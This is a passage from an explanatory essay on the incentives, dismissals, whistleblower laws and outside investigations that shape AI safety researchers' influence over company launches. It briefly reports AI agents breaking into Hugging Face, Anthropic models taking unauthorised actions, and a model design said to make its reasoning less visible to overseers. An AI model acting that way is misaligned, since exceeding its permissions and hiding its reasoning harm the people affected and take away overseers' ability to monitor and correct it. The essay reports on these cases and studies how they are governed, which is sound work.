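A one-off penalty for the security breaches cut Nadella's cash bonus for the previous year to $5.2 million, less than half of what the company's results alone would have earned him. The penalty cost him more than the formula could have, but his total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million (Quartz). His latest pay fell by $5.9 million, to $90.6 million, a drop that *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) links to weaker Xbox revenue. That drop is about four times the most that the security score could have paid him in 2025.

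Lower down the company, at least one hurried launch went ahead despite the review goal. In 2025 Microsoft added Grok Code Fast 1, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, to its coding assistant. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*, a repost of a newsletter from The Verge, quotes an employee who complained of "a rushed security review" and "a coerced and unwilling engineering team". This is one anonymous account, but Nadella's instruction was meant to cover launches like this.

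In November 2025 Microsoft simplified its performance reviews. Employees no longer have to answer a standard question about how they made the company more secure, though they still need at least one security goal. Nadella (2026) continued to name security as a priority in *Updates in two of our core priorities*.

The effect of the pay changes is hard to isolate because Microsoft did so much else at the same time. In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024), its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company had added 1,600 security engineers in a year and appointed senior security officers to oversee its engineering teams. If breaches had fallen, the extra engineers could have explained it as well as the bonuses. Security is also an easier case than most of what ethics researchers work on, since a break-in is usually easy to recognise once someone finds it,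 and Microsoft's customers include governments that can complain.

### How people game safety incentives

A firm can reward safety by giving the product team and the researchers a shared target, such as fewer than 2 bad medication conversations in a test of 200. This gives the team its own reason to build the filter, but the team can also repeat the test until the assistant passes. If the true rate is 2%, twice the limit, the assistant has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. Over ten tests on new conversations, the chance of passing at least once is about 61%. The researcher can prevent this by choosing the conversations and reporting every attempt. But a researcher whose own rating depends on the shared target also gains when the assistant passes, and might agree to an easier test.

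Making safety a criterion for promotion ties it to what people want most, and the incentive lasts longer than a quarterly target. But candidates write their own cases. They can describe a course they took or a minor flaw they fixed, and a manager who wants to promote them has little reason to question it. Candidates could also leave a flaw in an early version and take credit for fixing it. Microsoft's reviews used to include a similar question about diversity, and one employee who supported its aims found it "completely insincere and performative".

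A firm could instead delay credit for a launch. If product managers could cite a launch in a promotion case only after the product had been in use for six months, they would have to include complaints and incidents as well as user numbers. This improves how the firm measures launches, so it doesn't need a separate measure of safety. The firm would still miss harms that take years to appear, and ambitious people may leave for a firm that promotes them sooner.

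If a firm cuts pay after an incident, it doesn't have to measure safety in advance, but it gives people a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a team that reports a serious flaw loses 20% of its bonus, while a team that hides one loses the whole bonus if it is caught. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, hiding the flaw costs 10% of the bonus on average, half as much as reporting it. The firm would have to catch more than one in five hidden flaws for reporting to cost a team less than hiding. It would do better not to cut bonuses for flaws that teams report promptly, and to keep the penalty for teams that conceal flaws or launch despite a written warning.

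Firms can also penalize the wrong people, such as a careful team that had bad luck. A record of who overrode an objection would at least let the firm penalize that person.

### What researchers are rewarded for

Researchers' own incentives don't always favour safer products. Those on a research career ladder often need publications for promotion. A publishable paper usually needs a new method or a surprising finding, but the most useful work before a launch may be rerunning a known test. A researcher could spend three months building a medication filter that protects many users without producing a paper. Rohin Shah's wish for people who would "land" an obvious fix suggests that Google DeepMind has faced this problem too.

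Publishing lets outside experts check the work, and a researcher with a reputation beyond the firm has more to lose by slanting a result to please a product team. But firms commonly require permission to publish, so a researcher who hopes to write about the assistant may avoid annoying the people who must approve the paper.

Many researchers own shares in their employer, which can give them a financial interest in its launches. At a very large firm, one launch has a tiny direct effect on the value of those shares. If a delay costs a $2 trillion company $20 million, a researcher with $1 million in shares loses about $10. At a young AI developer, a late flagship model might reduce the company's value by 2%, and a researcher with the same holding would lose $20,000. Unvested shares matter more at both kinds of company, because employees usually forfeit them by leaving. A researcher who expects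 to receive $300,000 in shares over the next two years has a strong reason to stay on good terms with their manager.

Rewarding researchers for launches encourages them to help product teams, and teams will probably share more with someone who wants the product to ship. But it also gives researchers the product team's bias toward launching. A researcher whose promotion depends on launching an assistant would find it easier to believe that its safety filter is good enough. Rewarding researchers for the number of problems they find, or launches they stop, would encourage false alarms.

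Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests paying researchers a mostly fixed wage, since their best work is hard to measure. Their managers still have to decide whom to promote, and could use the same record of predictions that helps executives judge a researcher's warnings. If a researcher gives each of ten launches a 20% chance of serious complaints in the first month, about two should draw them. Someone else should choose the launches, because a researcher could otherwise get an excellent record by predicting that trivial changes will be harmless.

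## Dismissal, reorganisation and legal protection

Researchers who leave a firm lose most of their influence over its launches, because they lose access to the test systems, early news of product teams' plans, and the trust of any executive who had learned to take their warnings seriously. Researchers who stay can lose much of this too if the firm closes or reorganises their team. Raising an ethical problem is therefore a personal risk, as Ali and colleagues' interviewees knew.

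### Google's ethical AI team

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied AI ethics. With several colleagues and outside academics, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, which Google already used in its search engine. The paper covered the energy needed for training, biased training data, and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

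Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, defended this in an email to staff. He wrote that reviewers had received the paper one day before its deadline, instead of the two weeks Google required, and that it ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru had asked who the reviewers were and exactly what they had said, and had written that she would arrange a date to leave if Google refused. Dean said Google had accepted her resignation.

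Gebru said that Google had fired her. In a message she quoted publicly, a manager told her that she would leave sooner than she had proposed because of an email she had sent to colleagues criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. There is some basis for calling her departure either a resignation or a dismissal, since she had offered to leave under certain conditions, but Google chose the date and gave her conduct as the reason.

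Some colleagues doubted that Google normally applied its review rules this way. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for how well they covered earlier research. A firm is entitled to start enforcing a neglected rule, but if it starts with a paper that criticises its own technology, staff will suspect another motive.

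Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been using software to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, because collecting evidence of mistreatment can break a security rule.

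Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. Neither leader's dispute with the company was about a particular launch, but product teams lost their contacts on the team. Google put a vice president, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible AI work and promised to change how it handled some departures.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023 without accusing its members of wrongdoing. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported the closure in the newsletter Platformer, using a recording of an internal meeting and interviews with former employees. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product teams apply company rules written by a separate group, the Office of Responsible AI.

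In October 2022 Microsoft reorganised its ethics team, moving most of the members elsewhere and leaving about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told them that senior executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably wouldn't, because the pressures remained the same. He also said the team's work was moving into the product teams. About five months later Microsoft laid off the remaining members as part of a plan to cut 10,000 jobs.

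The team had tried to influence at least one launch. It warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from text, could damage artists' livelihoods by copying their styles, and suggested measures such as blocking living artists' names. Schiffer and Newton reported that Microsoft began testing the product in some countries without adopting those suggestions. Microsoft said it had changed the product before launch to address the team's concerns.

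Microsoft also said it had spent six years adding people to work on responsible AI in product teams and the central office. This reply deserves weight, since the central office continued to review sensitive uses after the closure and later reviewed products like Copilot Health. But the company had lost a group whose whole job was to work out what the principles meant for a product while engineers were still designing it.

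Closing a team removes its influence as thoroughly as dismissing its members does, but is much harder to challenge. An executive may close a team to save money or because two groups seem to be doing the same work, but an executive who is tired of the team's objections could give the same reasons. To tell these motives apart, it would help to know whether the firm cut similar teams equally, whether the cut came soon after a dispute, and who took over the work. A team can lose its budget even if nobody dislikes it, and the researchers who remain may conclude that they should look more useful to product managers, which could mean raising fewer objections.

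### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the accident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang had co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

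The three fired OpenAI employees gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies that they made public a week later. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes their posts about what OpenAI had told them.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
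| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | This was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and understood that senior people supported the work |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

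Korbak said he got no details and nothing in writing. He also said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

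Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises later Wall Street Journal reporting on the investigation. It reportedly began after a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which was said to make the model's reasoning less visible to people. The company suspected a leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had exchanged messages, reportedly set to disappear, with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The three deny being the source of the article and say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

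Outsiders can't establish who is right without knowing what the researchers told people outside OpenAI, what the policies said at the time, and whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs. The disappearing messages make this harder, since a deleted message can't prove a leak or clear its sender. OpenAI's statement also covers three people with different stories, so one of them could have broken a clear rule while another didn't.

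OpenAI's reference to "clear policies" and the researchers' claim that the company was writing policies during the investigation could both be true. The company might have had a clear rule against disclosing model designs but no settled rule on what Korbak could tell METR. Even a proven violation wouldn't establish the company's motive, because a company can enforce a rule selectively against people it finds troublesome. A record of speaking up about safety also doesn't show that someone kept the company's secrets.

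Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a report that the company later fired a senior safety executive after she opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague; she called the allegation "absolutely false".

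### Why colleagues go quiet

A dismissal can deter other researchers even if it was justified, because they usually don't see the evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that their company punishes people for talking to outside safety groups. The company then fires three people who talked to such groups and doesn't say exactly why. If these firings are five times as likely at a company that punishes such contact as at one that doesn't, the researcher should now put the chance at about 36%.

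Suppose also that, at a company that does punish it, a researcher who keeps up regular contact has a 10% chance each year of losing their job. For a researcher with $300,000 in unvested shares, the expected loss from keeping up the contact has risen from $3,000 to about $10,700 a year, and they may well stop. The result is the same whether or not the three people leaked anything.

Vague confidentiality rules can discourage researchers from seeking outside advice. If a company forbids showing outsiders a model's design but allows discussion of its test results, researchers can discuss the results without worrying. If it only forbids "mishandling sensitive information", a cautious researcher will avoid discussing either. The company may then lose advice it wanted and still stop few deliberate leakers, who already know they are breaking a rule.

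A company often has good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, such as the employee's privacy, a possible lawsuit, or the secret it is trying to protect. It can still publish the rule, telling staff which outside groups they may talk to, about what, through which app, and who has to approve it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for this kind of guidance. A precise rule makes it easier for staff to pass on information it doesn't cover, but the company can correct such gaps more easily than it can restore people's willingness to speak.

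It is hard to measure how much the October dismissals silenced others. The main evidence of fear comes from the three researchers, who had just lost their jobs and had an interest in describing the harm as large. Employees also fear things other than dismissal. More of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees kept quiet to avoid looking like troublemakers than to protect a job or promotion, so a firm that never fired anyone for speaking up could still have many silent employees.

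### Whether staff trust the reporting channels

Many AI companies have internal channels for reporting misconduct. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who report problems at these companies, interviewed current and former staff. In *Call on AI companies*, AIWI reports that many of them did not know, understand or trust the channels. One felt uncomfortable even asking about them. Another expected an official report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

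The interviews can't show what share of staff feel this way, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried. AIWI has also designed a survey of AI company insiders, with questions about barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. Because respondents may not want to give their names, AIWI plans to check that they work inside these companies by asking questions only an insider could answer.

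Outsiders can more easily check whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. According to *Call on AI companies*, five out of six companies did not when AIWI began its campaign in 2025. One unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. Anthropic later published its policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, welcomed this and wanted to see whether Anthropic would also publish how often people used its reporting channels and what happened afterwards.

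In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored the whistleblowing policies of eight companies. In its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), four companies scored 10 and three scored zero for anonymous reporting that lets investigators reply. The scores rate what companies promise in their policies, so an employee deciding whether to use a channel would probably learn more from what happened to the last five people who used it.

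### What California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees of AI developers a legal right to report dangers. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal research organisation LawAI. A firm that builds an assistant on another company's model may not be covered.

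The strongest protection is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety researchers at a frontier developer probably qualify, though LawAI expects that courts may have to decide exactly who does. A fairness researcher may not qualify. Contractors, whom companies often hire to test models, don't. An earlier version of the bill included them, but legislators took them out.

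Under the California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe it, but doesn't have to be right. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

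- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

In ordinary launch disputes, SB 53 helps researchers mainly through its rules on safety frameworks. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. Since breaking the framework is now illegal, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports it, including those not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower provisions. If executives skip a test that the framework requires, a researcher can report that without having to show that anyone might die.

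In 2024, OpenAI staff complained about the rushed launch of GPT-4o. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) describes how the company sped through safety testing to meet a May launch date, despite a pledge to the White House. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. The pledge was voluntary, so breaking it would not by itself have been illegal.

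SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. A covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so it did not protect Korbak for anything he told METR.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. This is a real improvement for a researcher whose concern would otherwise have to pass through four managers. But the channel only has to accept reports about catastrophic risks and violations of the act, and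 LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who wrote a report, since few people may know about any given problem.

A fired employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This matters because employees rarely see the records of why they were fired. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees. A company can still dismiss someone for unrelated misconduct, so a well-documented security violation would be a strong defence.

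The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A lawsuit by the employee could cost it much more. But Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law places a heavy burden on employees, who have to say what the risks are.

### New York, the European Union and federal bills

New York's general whistleblower law would probably suit the researcher with the medication transcripts better. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law, and it covers some contractors. LawAI points out that significant harm to even one person can be enough. An assistant that encourages patients to stop taking heart medicine could well meet that standard. The table assumes that the researcher works for a large frontier developer and makes the report to a recipient the law recognises.

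| Objection to a launch | California | New York's general law |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its published framework requires | Protected | Probably protected |
| The model could carry out a cyberattack by itself and cause $2 billion of damage | Protected for covered employees | Probably protected |
| The assistant encourages some users to stop taking heart medicine | Protected only if this breaks a law | Probably protected |
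| The assistant works worse in some languages | Protected only if this breaks a law | Protected only if this breaks a law |

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to set up reporting channels and protect the people who use them. It covers breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy. It also protects contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. In some circumstances it protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report. The EU's AI Act protects people who report violations of it, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. But researchers are generally protected only if they can connect their objection to a breach of the law.

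The proposed US federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in 2025, would go further than California's law. It would protect employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure broke no law. This would extend something like New York's protection to the whole country.

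The US Justice Department already offers rewards for information about some corporate crimes. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the department rewards only information it doesn't already have, which gives employees a reason to report to it before telling their company. The rewards may help expose fraud, but they do little for a researcher who wants a product manager to add a filter.

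Employment contracts can undermine these laws. The Information reports that until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent protected disclosures, but confidentiality agreements can still cover other disclosures.

### Objections that no law protects

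Most objections to a launch fall outside these legal protections. A researcher may believe that a chatbot flatters people, that a feed makes them angrier, or that a feature works badly for older users. These problems are not usually crimes and are unlikely to kill 50 people in one incident, so SB 53 would probably not have covered the objection of the OpenAI executive who reportedly opposed erotica on ChatGPT. A company can also close a team that raises such problems and cite its budget as the reason.

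Product teams and researchers disagree constantly, and a company has to be able to remove people who are bad at their jobs, even if they have recently criticised a launch. If the law protected every objection, an employee who expected a poor rating could file a complaint first. New York's standard of a substantial and specific danger avoids much of this problem and still covers far more than California's threshold.

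Legal protection also doesn't require companies to follow researchers' advice. Months before the Hugging Face accident, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter that Constantin describes. The executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests would put release dates at risk. SB 53, in force by the summer of the accident, could have protected the two employees from punishment if their warning met its conditions, but it did not require the executives to slow down.

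## Collective pressure and outside allies

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring couldn't make the executives slow down, and an executive risks very little by ignoring two people. Ignoring several hundred is riskier, and so is ignoring one person whom the company badly needs and a rival would hire immediately.

### Why numbers and outside offers matter

Suppose that delaying the medication assistant would cost the company $20 million, and that replacing an employee costs $500,000 in recruitment and lost work. If one researcher threatens to quit over the launch, replacing them would cost much less than the delay. But replacing all 40 engineers who maintain the assistant, if they threatened to quit together, would cost as much as the delay, and probably more, because nobody would be left to explain the system to the new engineers.

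The executive will also wonder whether the engineers mean it. If only a quarter would really leave, the expected loss falls to $5 million and the launch goes ahead. An outside offer makes the threat easier to believe, especially if a competitor has promised to replace the shares the employee would forfeit by leaving. But an offer only helps people the company wants to keep, and a product team that finds an ethics researcher annoying may be happy for them to leave.

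After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the directors brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days of his firing. The board had the formal authority to remove him, but it risked losing most of the company's staff if it didn't reverse its decision.

A collective threat is hard to start because nobody wants to be among the first few to sign. If 100 people are each willing to sign only after 50 others have, no one signs. Organisers can get round this by collecting names privately and publishing them only when there are enough, or by accepting anonymous signatures. Anonymous signatures carry less weight, though, because an executive can't tell whether they come from anyone the company needs.

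Publicity can hurt a company even if no employees quit. Job candidates may turn it down, and customers may ask the sales staff awkward questions.

### Google and Project Maven

Google supplied some of the software for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the total later reached about 4,000. They wanted Google to cancel the project and to adopt a public, enforced policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

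In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had won a lot, but less than they asked for. Google finished the contract and said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

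The signatories were fewer than 5% of the about 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company. Their demand was specific, and the contract was small. Press reports valued it at between $9 million and $15 million, although leaked emails showed that Google hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Some of the staff were also hard to replace. According to Bloomberg, a group of engineers in the cloud division refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military work, and the company postponed the feature.

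The protest didn't end Project Maven, because other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. Google also moved back towards the military, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped from its AI principles the promise about weapons and surveillance that executives had made under pressure less than seven years earlier. By then, large layoffs across the industry had probably made threats to quit less frightening to executives.

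When one company refuses a contract and another takes it, staff have a reason to organise across companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes one such attempt in 2026. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged the two companies to resist pressure to loosen their limits.

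### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest cross-company letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. "Pacing the Frontier" said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The letter asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" AI development.

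The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of them as saying "they don't want a pause".

A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

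Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which makes it weak evidence that staff can influence their employers. Unlike the Maven letter, which asked Google to give up a contract, this one asked a government to prepare for something that might be needed later. Mowshowitz thinks the wording was about as strong as it could be while still attracting important names. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, the bridge would be closed immediately.

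Several things followed, but it is difficult to credit the letter with any of them:

- Altman did not sign, according to AFP's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare*, but he said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily.
- OpenAI paused some training. It adopted the word "pacing" but stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".
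- Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions. By 1 September most of that training had resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).
- The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws called on companies to make an independently verified agreement to pace development, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

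The break-in alone gave the companies enough reason to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The letter may have mattered more for making a pause respectable to discuss. A researcher who asks for a slower training schedule can now point out that the company's own chief scientist has signed a statement about needing that option.

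### Resignation and its cost

Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, signed the July letter and resigned from Anthropic about six weeks later. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

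Two people still working at Anthropic then supported some of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Their statements were harder to dismiss because both men had kept their jobs and their access to Anthropic's models, but they might not have spoken publicly that week if Coxon had stayed.

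NPR reported that the resignation attracted attention from lawmakers. Shortly afterward, Altman promised outside evaluators more access to OpenAI, although the break-in and a similar pledge by Anthropic also put pressure on him to do so. There is no sign that the resignation delayed a launch.

A researcher can carry out a threat to resign only once. Afterwards, they can describe what they saw before they left, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement, but not what happens later. Albert Hirschman described the wider problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The possibility of leaving strengthens a complaint, but the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it gets worse. Later complaints are then weaker because the members who would have complained most effectively have gone.

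Suppose that eight researchers on a team of 20 would object to a reckless launch. Four of them resign, and the company replaces them from a pool of candidates in which only one in five would object. The team now has about five objectors instead of eight. If careful candidates stopped applying after reading about the resignations, the number may be closer to four.

Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff made a similar argument about the whole industry. Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026) summarises his view that they feel trapped because they believe less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down. That argument can justify staying at almost any company, so a researcher who relies on it should be able to name something that changed because they stayed. Resigning makes most sense for someone who no longer has any influence, or who knows something important that they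 can lawfully tell the public. It is probably a mistake for someone whom product managers still listen to.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

An outsider can support a researcher's objection without anyone having to resign. In an earlier example, a warning from a researcher who rarely raises false alarms had a 49% chance of being right. If an outside evaluator with the same record tests the product independently and also finds a serious flaw, the chance rises to about 94%. It rises much less if the outsider only rereads the researcher's transcripts, because both could be making the same mistake.

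The most detailed recent case is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, although the company had planned only one two-day visit at the end of July. One of them, Greenblatt, had reportedly exchanged messages with some of the dismissed OpenAI researchers. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back. In their second, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning.

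The investigators could state that the data was incomplete in a report that OpenAI knew they meant to publish, whereas an employee who made the same complaint might have waited a long time for an answer. The 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for the investigation, which he could hardly have done for an internal review he didn't know about.

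OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and the seven questions they answered were about what the AI agents had done. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans to fix the problem. The report therefore couldn't establish whether executives had ignored their staff. That question came up a month later, when The New York Times reported on company emails about the staff's security warnings, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

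The investigation also began after the damage was done. METR has since proposed that companies routinely log incidents in which agents misbehave and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A researcher could then log an incident before a launch without first persuading an executive to invite outside investigators.

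Permanent access for outside evaluators would go further. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both said they would welcome such evaluators inside their companies, with access like an employee's. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for this access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different,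 weaker commitment it had made at the White House.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Microsoft was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over the most advanced models:

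1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

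The accord had no deadlines, but in early December the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

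The accord could give a researcher at one of these companies three new places to take a finding: the internal team, the auditor and the committee. The committee may be the most useful because it is supposed to hear from the internal team and the auditor as well as the executives, so the directors could find out if an executive had played down a test result.

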